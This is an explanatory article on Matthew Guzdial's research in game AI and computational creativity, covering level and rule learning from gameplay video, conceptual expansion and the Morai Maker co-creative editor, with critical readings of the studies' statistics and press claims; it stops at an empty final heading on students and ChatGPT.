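# Matthew Guzdial: career and research in game AI and computational creativity

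## Georgia Tech to 2017: learning levels and rules from gameplay video

Matthew Guzdial is a computer scientist in Edmonton, Canada, who builds AI systems that make video game content or help people make it. The University of Alberta's *Matthew Guzdial* page for autumn 2026 lists him as an associate professor of computing science. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three national AI institutes, lists him on its own *Matthew Guzdial* page as a fellow and the holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research appointment.

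Guzdial's first degree was a bachelor's in Computational Media at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. On Georgia Tech's alumni page *Matthew Guzdial*, he recalls arriving with no plan beyond liking computers and media, then moving towards games because they seemed a largely unexplored medium. He did a few industry internships and some undergraduate research, and graduated with offers from both companies and universities. He also tried working in the games industry, with companies including EA Sports and Zynga, before deciding that "it wasn't for me", as he put it in Amii's *Creating Creative Computers* (2024). He wanted to build tools that would let other people make games.

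He stayed at Georgia Tech for a doctorate in computer science under Mark Riedl, who ran the Entertainment Intelligence Lab (Riedl has since renamed it the *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Lab*). In *Meet IC*, a 2019 Georgia Tech interview, Guzdial said he was interested both in getting machine learning to work in creative domains and in using cognitive models of creativity to improve machine learning. Games suited this research because a level has to work, and a researcher can check whether it does. Riedl told Vice in *This AI Learned How to Design Mario Levels by Watching YouTube* that this gave the group an objective way to measure progress.

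### The trouble with hand-written design knowledge

Procedural content generation (PCG) is the use of algorithms to make game content such as levels, maps, quests or rules. *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)* (Summerville, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field with Guzdial among its eight authors, sorts the usual methods by how they arrive at content. Many commercial games use grammars or noise functions that build content in a pipeline without evaluating it. Search-based generators, often evolutionary algorithms, produce many candidates and keep those that score well on an evaluation function. Solver-based generators look for content that satisfies a list of constraints. In nearly all of these methods, a designer or researcher writes the algorithm, constraints and objectives by hand.

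Procedural content generation via machine learning (PCGML) is the generation of game content by models trained on existing game content. Summerville and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the trained model's output is itself the content, such as a level or a card, which excludes search-based generators that use a neural network only to score candidates. With PCGML, a designer can supply examples of what is wanted instead of turning design knowledge into code.

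That step took a lot of work. In his lecture slides *Creative Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning*, Guzdial listed what traditional PCG requires: a design expert, a computer science expert, and time to encode the design expert's knowledge in a program. After that, every design change takes more work than before. Hand-written rules also carry their writer's biases, which is fine if the writer is the game's designer but more of a problem otherwise.

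Hand-written design knowledge also poses a problem for computational creativity, the study and building of programs whose behaviour an observer would call creative. If a person writes the design knowledge into a program and the program produces something clever, it is unclear whether the person or the program was creative. In his dissertation, *Combinational machine learning creativity*, Guzdial (2019) gave this as a reason to replace authored knowledge with learned knowledge.

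Other groups had already trained generators on the levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, Nintendo's side-scrolling platform game. But someone had to transcribe those levels or write code to extract them from the game's files, and a static map doesn't show how people play. Guzdial and Riedl instead used gameplay videos, which were plentiful online, came in a few interchangeable formats, and showed what players did as well as what designers had built.

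### From recordings to new levels

They presented the first version of their system in June 2015. As Guzdial and Riedl (2016), in *Toward Game Level Generation from Gameplay Videos*, describe it, the input was eleven recordings of people playing *Super Mario Bros.* from start to finish, plus a sheet of 102 sprites, the small images from which the game assembles its screen. OpenCV, an open-source machine vision toolkit, matched every frame against the sheet and produced a list of sprites with their coordinates. The program cut each recording into sections wherever the contents of the screen changed by more than a tenth, and kept the sections where the player had spent longer than average, on the assumption that a slow stretch probably held something worth learning: a cluster of coins, say, or a hard jump. (Mario's death turns the screen black, which looked to the program like the end of a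 level, so the researchers used only recordings in which an expert never died.)

A clustering algorithm then grouped the sections by how many of each sprite they contained. It found 21 clusters, 18 of which had a theme that a person could recognise, such as underwater or treetops. The three largest clusters had no recognisable theme.

Within each cluster, the program joined touching sprites of the same kind into shapes and recorded the direction and distance from every shape to every other. It grouped shapes that looked alike and sat in similar places, then used these groups to estimate the probability that one kind of shape would accompany another at a given distance. For example, leaves nearly always had bark close by. To make a new section, the program started from one shape and added others until the sprite counts matched those of an original section and every required neighbour was in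 place.

Two thresholds controlled the output. The first set how probable a relationship had to be before the program treated it as required, and the second set how well a new shape had to fit the existing ones. With a strict fit, 17 original treetop sections yielded 151 distinct new ones; with a looser fit, they yielded 334. A Georgia Tech news release (2015) gave these figures as the output of the whole system, but both come from the treetop cluster alone, which the researchers had picked because its many gaps made playable sections hard to produce. In samples of twenty sections, the share that Mario could cross tended to fall as the fit loosened (a correlation of 0.88 between strictness and playability), so a fair part of the extra output was likely unplayable. The first threshold should have controlled how closely sections kept to the original style, but it showed no clear relationship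 with the researchers' measure of style, which Guzdial and Riedl reported as a negative result.

Still, some of the output was both new and sensible. Guzdial told Vice about a tree with a branch, which didn't exist in the original game but was consistent with the relationships the program had learned.

Whole levels came the next year. Guzdial and Riedl (2016), in *Game Level Generation from Gameplay Videos*, used nine recordings, which the program divided into 13,492 chunks and sorted into 69 categories. It also learned which categories tend to follow which, so that a random walk through this network gave a plan for a level and the shape model filled in each chunk. When choosing where to put the next shape, the program tried to maximise

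$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(g_i \mid g_j, r_{i-j})$$

where $N$ is the number of shapes in the chunk, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are two of them, and $r_{i-j}$ is the position of one relative to the other. A chunk scores well if its shapes stand to one another as shapes do in the recordings. The formula can therefore grade any level, including ones that other programs or people have made.

The researchers recruited 73 people online to test the system's levels. Each played Nintendo's Level 1-1, then one level from the new system and one from either of two rival generators. Sam Snodgrass and Santiago Ontañón had built one rival, and Steve Dahlskog and Julian Togelius the other, both from the game's level data. Players ranked the video-trained system's levels as more Mario-like than those of both rivals (p = 0.017 and p = 0.038), and ranked their design second only to Nintendo's. They also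 ranked the levels as more fun than the Snodgrass generator's, but found no significant difference in fun from the Dahlskog generator's.

Guzdial and Riedl also used the players' rankings to check the formula. In *Learning to Blend Computer Game Levels* (2016), they report 75 respondents and compare the order in which people ranked levels with the order the formula gave. They measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none and negative values mean opposite orders.

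| What players ranked | Correlation with the formula |
|---|---|
| Style ("Mario-like") | 0.61 |
| Design | 0.52 |
| Fun | 0.27 |
| Creativity | −0.16 |
| Challenge | −0.39 |
| Frustration | −0.44 |

The figure for style is good evidence that the model had picked up something players notice. I would be more careful with the figure for design, because one of the three levels was always a real one from the Nintendo game the model had trained on, and players tended to rank it first. Some of the agreement may just reflect real Mario levels ranking above generated ones. Guzdial and Riedl attributed the creativity result to the lack of a shared idea of what makes a level creative, and players' creativity rankings did fail to separate the generators. But a formula that rewards similarity to existing levels was also unlikely to measure creativity well.

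The same paper describes an early attempt to go beyond imitating existing levels. The program matched relationships in one kind of level to similar relationships in another. If Goombas (small walking enemies) related to the ground roughly as squids related to sea blocks, it could swap one for the other and build a blended model. Since players did not agree on creativity, the researchers tested the blends on two levels from a later Mario game in which Nintendo's designers had mixed level types. Blended models gave both levels significantly higher scores than the unblended model did. The score for the level that mixed castle and open-air elements reached the range of ordinary Mario levels, but the score for the mostly open-air level with a little underwater scenery stayed below that range. One generated blend put lava in place of the ground because the program had no information about what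 lava does.

### From levels to rules

A model of where shapes go contains no rules for things like what lava does. Guzdial, Boyang Li and Riedl took up those rules in *Game Engine Learning from Video*, a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in Melbourne in August 2017. In the paper, "game engine" means only the set of IF-THEN rules that determines how a game changes from one frame to the next. Commercial engines such as Unity also draw the graphics and play the sound.

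The program began, as before, by finding the sprites in each frame. It then matched each sprite to its nearest counterpart in the following frame, using an "empty" sprite as the match for anything that had just appeared or vanished. Next it rewrote each frame as a list of seven types of fact: a sprite's image and size, its position, its horizontal velocity, its vertical velocity, its horizontal distance from each other sprite, its vertical distance from each other sprite, and how far the camera had moved along the level. The researchers added the camera fact after early attempts in which the scenery seemed to slide backwards whenever the view scrolled forwards.

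The program started with an engine that had no rules and so predicted that nothing would ever change. It worked through the video, predicting each next frame and counting the pixels it got wrong. If the count exceeded a threshold, it searched for a better engine, then restarted from the first frame to make sure the change had not made an earlier prediction worse.

The search was greedy, meaning it always pursued the most promising candidate so far. It ranked candidates by the number of wrong pixels plus the number of rules, preferring lower totals, so it favored the shorter of two engines that predicted equally well. The program could make a new candidate from any engine by adding a rule, cutting a rule's conditions, extending a rule to another sprite, or turning a rule into a player control.

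Suppose Mario is standing still on the ground, with a cloud overhead and a bush to his left, and in the next frame he starts to run. The engine predicted that he would stay still, so the program begins its search and adds a rule that changes the fact VelocityX ⟨mario1, 0⟩ to VelocityX ⟨mario1, 5⟩, raising his horizontal speed from zero to five pixels a frame. The program makes every other fact in the scene a condition of the rule, because it has not yet determined which ones matter. The rule therefore applies only when there is a cloud above Mario and a bush beside him.

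Later in the video, Mario starts moving again, this time next to a pipe under an open sky. The rule does not apply, so the prediction fails. The program could add a second rule for this scene, but the engine is shorter if it keeps the first rule with only the conditions that both scenes share. It therefore removes the cloud and the bush from the rule's conditions and keeps the ground under Mario's feet.

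The slimmed-down rule, however, makes Mario run in frames where the player has pressed nothing. Marking it as a control rule fixes this. The engine then predicts one frame in which the rule fires and one in which it does not, and the program keeps whichever is closer to the real frame. Control rules still have conditions, so an engine can represent the fact that Mario cannot jump when he is already in the air.

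This procedure removes a needless condition only if the video contains a counterexample. If Mario had never started moving without a cloud above him, the cloud would have stayed in the rule. For the same reason, the engine could contain only what the player in the recording made happen.

People had to write the code for each type of fact by hand, so a system meant to do without authored knowledge still contained a good deal of it. With a low error threshold, learning a single level could take up to two weeks on a 2013 iMac. The facts could not represent the player's death or the move from one level to the next, so the program could not have learned either, however much video it had.

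### Two tests of the learned engine

The researchers first tested how well the engine predicted frames. They trained it on the 1,569 frames of a player who had rushed through Level 1-1 and tested it on the frames of another who had explored the level. They compared it with a convolutional neural network, a kind of network suited to images, trained on the same frames, and with a baseline that repeated the previous frame. The engine's predictions were significantly closer to the true frames than the network's (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) and the baseline's.

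Beating the repeated frame matters more than it may seem to, because very little changes between one frame and the next. "Nothing happens" is therefore a good guess most of the time, and an engine full of wrong rules would do worse. The win over the network is weaker evidence. Networks of this kind usually need far more than 1,569 images, and this one worked on small grey versions of the frames, without a sprite sheet or a ready-made notion of velocity. The engine may also have had help at test time. Its prediction step used the real frame to choose among possible frames, so if the researchers kept that step in the test, the engine had some information about which buttons the player had pressed. The network had a smaller advantage, because the researchers used its results on the test video to decide when to stop training it. The result shows that a rule learner with well-chosen facts can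 do a lot with under two minutes of video, but the experiment did not test whether it would have beaten a network with plenty of data.

In the second test, Guzdial, Li and Riedl built simple agents that learned by repeated trial to finish Level 1-1 in *Infinite Mario*, an imitation of the game used in research. One type of agent started from scratch, another got a head start from simulating the game with its true engine, and a third got the same head start from the learned engine. The researchers ran 100 agents of each type and recorded how many rounds of learning each needed to first reach the end of the level. Both kinds of head start helped. There was no significant difference between the true engine and the learned one (p = 0.5783), and the researchers call the two "indistinguishable, at least for this task".

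That is a little too strong. A p-value of 0.58 means that the data would be unsurprising if the two engines were equally useful. They might be just as unsurprising if one engine were moderately better but the agents' results varied too much for the test to detect it. To argue for equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference was negligible, then show that the real one was smaller. The program had also trained on this level, and the researchers did not expect so close a match on levels with other mechanics. The comparison with the agents that started from scratch supports a sounder finding, that the learned rules were good enough to be useful to a player.

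### "AI recreates Super Mario Bros."

Press coverage claimed more than the paper did. On 7 September 2017, the university published *Artificial Intelligence Uses Less Than Two Minutes of Videogame Footage to Recreate Game Engine* (2017), which described learning "a complete game engine" and defined the term as the software that governs everything from character movement to rendering graphics. The program had learned only rules of movement and collision for one level, in a version of the game where Mario could not die. A few days later, SiliconANGLE's *AI recreates Super Mario Bros. by watching gameplay videos* (2017) added that the AI could make its own games, which the paper leaves to future work. Scripps News' *A Computer Rebuilt 'Super Mario' From Video Of Someone Playing It* credited the result to a neural network, but that was the method the program had outperformed.

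The Verge published the most careful account, though its headline, *AI learns to re-create Super Mario Bros. by watching someone else play it*, was much like the others. The article called the recreations "glitchy, but passable" and explained that the researchers had supplied the sprites and the basic concepts, and that the method worked only for two-dimensional platform games. *Joint Level Generation and Translation Using Gameplay Videos* (2023), a later paper on learning from video, points out that even within that genre, the earlier level generator had needed new code and a new sprite sheet for every game. Guzdial told The Verge that he could imagine a future version analysing "limited domains of reality". Meanwhile, the group had moved on to *Mega Man*.

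## 2018 to 2020: recombining learned games and designing with an AI partner

With *Mega Man* and *Kirby's Adventure*, two more platform games for the same Nintendo console, the group had three learned games, and Guzdial wanted a program that could design a fourth. More training would not be enough, because a model trained on Mario levels produces Mario-like levels. He turned to combinational creativity, which means making something new by recombining parts of existing knowledge, such as putting a bird's wings on a horse to create Pegasus.

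In *Combinatorial Creativity for Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning* (2017), Guzdial and Riedl compared their new method for combining ideas by computer with three older ones. All of them start from two networks of linked ideas and a list of which ideas match. Conceptual blending merges the matching ideas and keeps as much of everything else as it can, so "house" and "boat" become a houseboat. Amalgamation picks one idea from each matching pair, so a red French car and an old German car can give an old red French car but never a Franco-German one. Compositional adaptation breaks both networks into pieces and joins the pieces wherever a match allows, which can produce something as small as "house on water".

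Guzdial's own method, conceptual expansion, builds a new concept from weighted and filtered parts of many learned ones. It was the subject of his July 2019 dissertation. He hypothesized that, for problems that require combining aspects of distinct examples, conceptual expansion can create a greater range of things than the older methods or methods with no explicit model of combination, and that the results can score higher on value, surprise and novelty.

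Guzdial and Riedl had already tested the claim about range in their 2017 comparison. They took learned models of five types of Mario level, paired them in all ten ways, and used each method to produce every combination it could. They counted a combined model as a success if it differed enough from both original models and a game-playing program could finish more than half of its levels. Conceptual expansion produced 15,290 successes, blending 1,820, compositional adaptation 1,800 and amalgamation 10.

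Under a third of the conceptual expansions succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the compositions. A program that joined pieces at random had nearly four times as many successes as conceptual expansion, though the researchers thought its levels looked nothing like Mario. Conceptual expansion therefore produces a wider range of results than the older methods, but many of them are bad, and anyone who uses it needs a good way to filter them out.

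### Building a Goomba without a Goomba

To recombine whole games, the program first learned each game's levels and rules from video, much as before, and merged them into a single network called a game graph. Every sprite is a node. Some edges record the shapes a sprite forms, how many copies appear together and where it sits relative to other sprites. Other edges record the conditions and effects of rules. Each of the three graphs had dozens of nodes and more than a thousand edges.

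The program can turn a game graph back into a playable game, so editing the graph changes the game. For example, altering two edges can double the height of Mario's jump. One edge sets his starting speed and the other sets the point where he begins to slow down.

Conceptual expansion builds each node of a new graph from nodes in the old ones:

$$CE^{X}(F, A) = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_n f_n$$

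Here $X$ is the target concept, $F$ is the set of existing nodes the program draws on, each with its edges, and $A$ is a set of filters. Each filter $a_i$ is a list with an entry for every value on the edges of $f_i$. An entry of 0 drops a value, 1 keeps it, and other numbers scale it.

Suppose the program has no examples of a Goomba but has a node for the Waddle Doo, an enemy from *Kirby's Adventure* that moves left, falls and jumps. A Goomba does not jump, so the filter [1, 0, …] keeps the edges for moving left and drops those for jumping. If the Goomba should also walk half as fast, the entry for walking speed becomes 0.5. Anything the Waddle Doo lacks, such as a rule for what happens when Mario lands on it, has to come from another node with its own filter. Amalgamation could not do any of this because it can only use whole nodes.

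There are endless possible filters, so the program starts from a guess. It matches each node of the new game to similar nodes in the known games and gives the closest match the most weight. Then it tries ten random changes, each adding a source node, removing one or altering some weights. It keeps the best change if that improves the game's score, and stops if none does.

*Automated Game Design via Conceptual Expansion* (Guzdial and Riedl, 2018) describes the method's first test on whole games. The researchers gave the program two of the three games and half of the third, either its level design or its rules. The score measured closeness to the half it had, and the researchers then checked how close it had come to the hidden half. In five of six cases it came closer than blending, a genetic algorithm, or copying whichever known game was nearer. The exception was the rules of *Mega Man*, where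 copying did better (an error of 0.148 against 0.189). One of the five wins was very narrow (0.126 against 0.130), and the researchers report one figure per case with no measure of spread, so a rerun might not give five out of six.

Someone who wants a new game has no existing game to use as a target. Guzdial told Georgia Tech (2018) that the group had not yet found a way for the AI to distinguish good from bad. The program had produced an enemy that could neither move nor die, and a power-up that moved away whenever the player came near. Vice highlighted a better result, Killer Bounce, in which the player bounces constantly and destroys every block they touch. According to AI Business' *AI as a video game designer* (2021), the program had combined the Goomba, which Mario squashes by landing on it, with the ground.

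The formula also works outside games. *Combinets* (Guzdial and Riedl, 2019) applied it to the weights of neural networks that classify images, on the idea that a network trained on horses and birds should need few pictures to recognise a pegasus. In the largest test, the researchers took a network trained on ten kinds of image and gave it ten examples each of a hundred other kinds. The recombined network classified 11.13% of test images correctly, against 6.43% for ordinary transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another task with little data. (Both beat chance, which is about 1% with a hundred classes, although the paper says only the recombined network did.) The advantage disappears when data are plentiful. With all 500 training pictures of grassy plains, a network trained in the standard way recognised 83% of plains and the recombined network about 50%. The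 images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers did not use the usual methods of expanding a small dataset, such as flipping the pictures.

### Nine games and 156 players

In *Conceptual Game Expansion*, Guzdial and Riedl (2020) had people play generated games. They posted the study after Guzdial had moved to the University of Alberta. This time the program had no target game, so they wrote a score that gave up to one point each for novelty, surprise and value, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three ingredients of creativity.

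Novelty was the new game's distance from the most similar game available to the program. For surprise, the program mapped the parts of each original game to corresponding parts of the other two. This mapping stood in for a player's expectations, and the program measured how far the new game departed from it. Value is very hard to compute, so the researchers used challenge as a substitute. A simulated player tried five pieces of a level, and the score rose as the player's progress, deaths and falls came closer to those in the original games.

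For the games' art, the researchers chose a sheet of ready-made sprites by the artist GrafxKid. They asked seven human designers to make a platform game from the same sprites, and three agreed. The researchers then generated three more games with conceptual expansion and one with each of the older methods.

None of the expansion games is much of a platformer. In the first, the player constantly flies to the right and dies on touching almost anything. The second resembles *Flappy Bird*, a phone game in which the player taps to stay in the air, but has nothing to dodge. The third is similar but has stranger scenery and a patch of what one participant called "anti-gravity". Of the games made by the older methods, the amalgam is almost impossible to lose, and the blend turns the player into a crab's arm at the end of every frame.

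The researchers recruited 156 people through social media, many of them familiar with game development or AI. Each played one game of each kind in random order and ranked the three. Because chance had spread people unevenly over the six possible orders, the main analysis used 19 from each, or 114 in all. These were the median ranks, where 1st means the most fun, the most frustrating and so on:

| | Human designers | Conceptual expansion | Older methods |
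|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Liked | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Challenging | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Surprising | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Frustrating | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Creative | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |

The clearest result was that players ranked the expansion games as more surprising than the human games (p = 1.95 × 10⁻¹³) and the older methods' games (p = 4.83 × 10⁻⁶). Players also found the expansion games less fun than the human games, liked them less, and found them more frustrating than either of the other kinds. The differences in fun and liking between the expansion games and the older methods' games were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Creativity rankings did not differ significantly among the three kinds of games, much as in the 2016 Mario study.

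In their abstract, Guzdial and Riedl call the expansion games "indistinguishable from human games in terms of challenge". The test behind this claim gave p = 0.041, which counts as a difference under the common threshold of 0.05. They set their threshold at 0.01 because they were running many tests. Since they hoped to find no difference, the stricter threshold made it easier to succeed. It is sensible for researchers who hope to find a difference and want to avoid false positives.

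Even at a significance threshold of 0.01, the game-by-game ratings show a difference in challenge between the first expansion game and one of the human games. The narrower claim that the expansion games were clearly more challenging than the older methods' games (p = 7.61 × 10⁻⁹) and came closer to the human ones is well supported.

Almost everyone could tell which games a machine had made. One clue was that all the generated games ran in the Unity engine, while two of the three human-made games were written in JavaScript. The generated games were also very odd. Players who recognised them as machine-made may have let that affect their rankings.

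Guzdial and Riedl mostly blame how they scored games. Two of the three points rewarded novelty and surprise, and the third covered only challenge, so nothing rewarded fun. The problem grew with each game, because every finished game joined the set of known games that the next had to differ from. The greedy search probably contributed too by settling on the first local optimum it found, which left the three games rather alike.

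The ratings fit this account. Players found the first expansion game significantly more fun than the second and third. The researchers could not detect a difference in fun between it and one of the human games, by Chris DeLeon, or between it and two of the older methods' games. Three games from a single run are weak evidence, though, and the first may just have been lucky. The older methods used the same score, which also fits this account. Conceptual expansion had more combinations to choose from, so it could push novelty and surprise higher, and players got more of what the score rewarded and less of what it left out.

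Guzdial and Riedl doubted that anyone would soon find a general formula for a good game, and suggested letting a person guide the search instead.

### Morai Maker

Guzdial had already built a co-creative tool, software in which a person and an AI both contribute to the same design. He and his colleagues named it Morai Maker after Nintendo's level-building game *Mario Maker*, because theirs had "more AI". They built the editor with the Unity engine, and Unity supported the project with a 2018 fellowship from its programme for graduate research on machine learning in game-making tools. Guzdial credits the fellowship to Morai Maker in Willis's *What's in a game?* (2019).

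The designer starts with an empty Mario-style level and places ground, enemies and scenery from a palette. When the designer presses "End Turn", the AI, which can only add to the level, places pieces one by one while the camera follows. The designer can then delete any of these pieces and carry on.

In *Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager*, Guzdial, Chen and colleagues (2019) first tried three existing level generators as design partners. A Markov chain chose each tile based on a two-by-two square. Guzdial and Riedl's model of shapes used a stretch of level 16 tiles wide. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, used nearly the whole level. Each of the 91 participants designed two levels, with a different partner and up to fifteen minutes for each, then ranked the two partners. The researchers analysed only the 84 participants who had actually used both.

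There was no clear favorite among the AI partners. When asked which they would rather use again, people chose the Markov chain 32 times out of 56, the shape model 28 and the LSTM 24. On average they deleted 60% of what the AI added. Their answers were still consistent, in that someone who found a partner more fun nearly always wanted to use it again. Guzdial and colleagues concluded that designers differ too much for any fixed partner to suit them all, and Guzdial later told AI Business that individuals "had very strong preferences".

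The study cannot quite support that. Ranking two partners shows which one a person preferred but not by how much. Each person also worked with each partner only once, so a preference might reflect one good session rather than a lasting taste. The participants' comments are better evidence. One called the LSTM "pretty smart overall", while another was disappointed by its lack of creativity.

The researchers then trained a new partner, a convolutional neural network, on the logs of these sessions. The reward was 1 if the designer had preferred to reuse that session's partner and −1 if not, minus 0.1 for every addition the designer had deleted. *Co-Creative Level Design via Machine Learning* (Guzdial, Liao and Riedl, 2018) reports that, in a simulation with the logs of eleven people held back from training, the new partner earned 53.9% of the available reward on average, while the three older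 partners averaged slightly below zero. The simulation assumed that people would have built the same levels whatever the AI did, and it gave no reward or penalty for additions that could not be judged from the logs.

They also let the network keep learning as it worked through each person's log. The average rose to 56.6% when the network started afresh with each person, and fell to 53.1% when it carried over what it had learned from one person to the next. Those are small changes across eleven people, but individual results varied much more. Results improved a great deal for the two people with the most turns and got worse for three others. The network may need more turns to adapt to a designer than most people gave it.

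The finished tool did adapt during use, gaining 0.1 for each addition the designer kept and losing 0.1 for each one they deleted. To test it, Guzdial and colleagues contacted 24 designers with published games. Sixteen agreed, but network problems ruled out two. The remaining 14 each made two levels while thinking aloud, and the AI carried what it learned from the first level into the second.

Nine of the 14 designers said they would rather use the tool with the AI, two preferred it without, and three had no preference. Nine felt that the AI was adapting to them, and seven that it was collaborating. Nine found the second session more fun than the first, but a 9–5 split is quite likely by chance, so this is weak evidence that the AI adapted successfully. The designers may also just have been getting used to the editor, and the study had no comparison group with an AI that did not adapt. They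 deleted 45% of the AI's additions, down from 60% in the earlier study, but the earlier participants were different people with less experience, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the drop.

The designers' remarks show more clearly where the adaptation fell short. The AI tied each lesson to a place in the level, so deleting a block in one spot did not stop it from adding the same block elsewhere. One man who wanted gaps for players to jump over kept finding them filled with ground, and finally told it to "quit filling in the gaps!" A researcher was available to explain the AI's choices, but only three people asked. The others made up their own theories. One decided the AI was adding things to help the players, even though he had asked whether it modeled the game's mechanics and was told it did not.

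From the recordings, the researchers identified four roles that people wanted the same AI to play:

- **Friend.** Some treated the session as fun and did not mind much what came of it. One woman opened her second level by ending her turn at once, to see "what my friend comes up with".
- **Collaborator.** Others wanted an equal. One complained that a design partner should contribute nearly complete ideas, where the AI made small edits.
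- **Student.** Some expected the AI to follow their rules. One man was pleased that it tried to copy him, and another spoke of its "illegal" suggestions.
- **Manager.** A few took the AI's additions as instructions or as a verdict on their work. One added blocks "to satisfy its needs".

People moved between these roles within a session, and the researchers do not count how many took each one. Guzdial said in Georgia Tech's *AIs and Humans Become 'Creative Equals' with New Design Tool* (2019) that nobody had built the roles into the model. To handle designers' different expectations, he and his colleagues thought that telling them plainly what the AI could and could not do would help more than making it adapt better.

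## University of Alberta and Amii from 2019: posts, laboratory, teaching and public commentary

Guzdial finished his dissertation in July 2019, and by October he was an assistant professor of computing science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. In an interview for the university that month, he told Willis that he had stayed in academia instead of going into industry mainly because he loved teaching. He had already taught courses on game AI and machine learning at Georgia Tech. He also thought academics had a responsibility to spread knowledge outside the classroom. He has since explained AI to the student newspaper and to technology reporters, and in July 2026 he gave a talk to a club on AI's history, data centres, benefits and risks.

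In the same interview he named three aims for his research. He wanted to use a kind of artificial creativity to improve transfer learning, so that machine learning would need less training data. He wanted to build tools that let novices use machine learning to make things as large as a whole video game. And he wanted to apply machine learning to creative work, including visual art and commentary as well as games. All three aims continued his earlier work. *Combinets* had tried the first idea on image classifiers, and Morai Maker was roughly the second kind of tool, though it only made levels, and published designers, not novices, tested the finished version. He still used games for much of the work because many of them simplify the real world's physics, characters and surroundings.

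### The chair and its date

The University of Alberta and the provincial government founded Amii in 2002. It later became a separate non-profit but still works closely with the university. In 2017 the federal government chose CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to lead a $125 million national AI strategy with Amii, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. According to Amii's *Five New CIFAR AI Chairs* (2019), the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs accounted for $86.5 million in federal money over five years. The programme gives chair holders, who work at universities, long-term funding for research and training students.

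Sources give different dates for when Guzdial became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR's biography of him gives 2019, but he is not among the five new Edmonton chairs listed in Amii's article of December 2019. Amii (2021) named him on 19 January 2021 as one of fifteen new chairs at the institute, out of 29 across the country. CIFAR may have counted from the year he joined the university, but neither organisation explains the difference. January 2021 is the safer date, at least for the public announcement.

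Several of the others on the 2021 list also worked on games. Michael Bowling's team had built the first AI to beat professionals at a two-player form of no-limit poker, Martin Müller had produced Go programs, and Levi Lelis wanted programs to devise strategies that people could read and learn from. All three were interested in how to play games well, while Guzdial's entry was the only one about making them.

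### Rank and awards

His current rank differs between sources. The University of Alberta's page for autumn 2026 lists him as an associate professor, the university's staff directory and CIFAR's biography list him as an assistant professor, and Amii's profile lists him as a professor.

Guzdial is very likely an associate professor. The autumn 2026 page is the only one of the four that covers a particular term. The newest publication in CIFAR's biography is from 2023, so the biography probably hasn't been updated since his promotion. Amii's profile mentions an honour from 2025, so it can't be that old, but people often use "professor" for anyone who teaches at a university, and the university is unlikely to list a full professor as an associate one.

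In 2025, Guzdial received a science fellowship from the Edmonton Space & Science Foundation. Amii also lists an early-career researcher award from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), a federal agency that funds university research, but gives no year for it.

Amii and CIFAR both list best-paper awards in computational creativity for Guzdial in 2017 and 2019. Amii lists only these two and attributes both to the International Conference on Computational Creativity. CIFAR also lists a 2016 award from the Association for Computational Creativity, which runs the conference. The 2016 award may well be real, since CIFAR's list is generally more detailed, but the other two are better supported.

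CIFAR also lists two smaller honours from 2018, when Guzdial was still a doctoral student. One was a place as a young researcher at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting in Germany where students and early-career researchers meet winners of major prizes in mathematics and computing. The other was for best programme committee member at AIIDE, an academic conference on AI in games and other digital entertainment. Programme committee members review submitted papers. He has also helped to organise AIIDE and a workshop on extracting knowledge from games.

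### The GRAIL Lab and teaching

At Alberta, Guzdial heads the GRAIL (Games Research, AI, and Learning) Lab. The lab works on procedural content generation, mainly for video games, and on user modelling, which here means using AI to understand players, designers and other users. It also applies ideas from computational creativity to general problems in machine learning, particularly transfer learning and explainable AI, which aims to make an AI system's decisions understandable to people.

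The aims Guzdial gave Willis in 2019 did not explicitly include user modelling or explainable AI. Both are relevant to the problems designers had with Morai Maker, whose AI was slow to learn what they wanted and hard to understand.

The lab's publications include work on rhythm games, a tool for making game mechanics, and a farming game in which an AI "director" selects the player's quests. The work on transfer learning extends beyond games. CIFAR's biography of Guzdial gives the example of getting a large music model to generate Iranian folk music, which had not been part of its training.

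In his first winter term at Alberta, Guzdial was due to teach a course on how the games industry uses AI. He was developing it with Nathan Sturtevant, one of the five chairs Amii announced in December 2019. Sturtevant studies search, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of moves towards a goal. Games commonly use it to plan characters' routes across a map. The university's directory also lists Guzdial under CMPUT 499, a one-on-one study course.

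### Creative work and creative jobs

In September 2024 Guzdial discussed computational creativity with Revan MacQueen, a machine learning resident at Amii. Amii summed up his work as treating AI as a tool to enhance human creativity, not replace it. Guzdial said he would like anybody to be able to make a game, including your mother or grandmother.

He also thought that people who build AI could learn from the variety of human methods. A language model writes every essay the same way, one word at a time, while people might begin with an outline, write from start to finish, or write the conclusion first. Guzdial wondered whether a program could work in some of these other ways.

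The example is a little dated because developers have since trained models to work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can always ask for an outline first. But his interest in variety doesn't depend on the example, and it fits what he and his colleagues had concluded about designers from the Morai Maker studies.

Whether AI supports or replaces creative people also depends on how their employers use it, and here Guzdial's emphasis shifted during 2023. In a March interview with the University of Alberta's student newspaper, The Gateway, *Ask a prof is AI software plagiarism* (2023), he said that arts students probably didn't need to worry much about AI taking their jobs. He called the systems "brittle and liable to break in weird ways" and said companies used them to give an artist or writer a starting point to edit.

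He was more worried by September, when he spoke to The Gateway again for *Can generative AI and academic integrity co-exist?*. He now expected AI to start replacing people's jobs. He also expected that people would still have to check its work, and that employers would underpay and undervalue them for it.

Both remarks describe much the same arrangement, in which a machine produces a draft and a person fixes it. In March this was a reason to think the job would survive, and in September a reason to think it would get worse. Both could be true, and the second is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will support creative workers. A tool can help artists who choose to use it while leaving others, whose employers chose it for them, with duller work and less pay.

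### Students and ChatGPT

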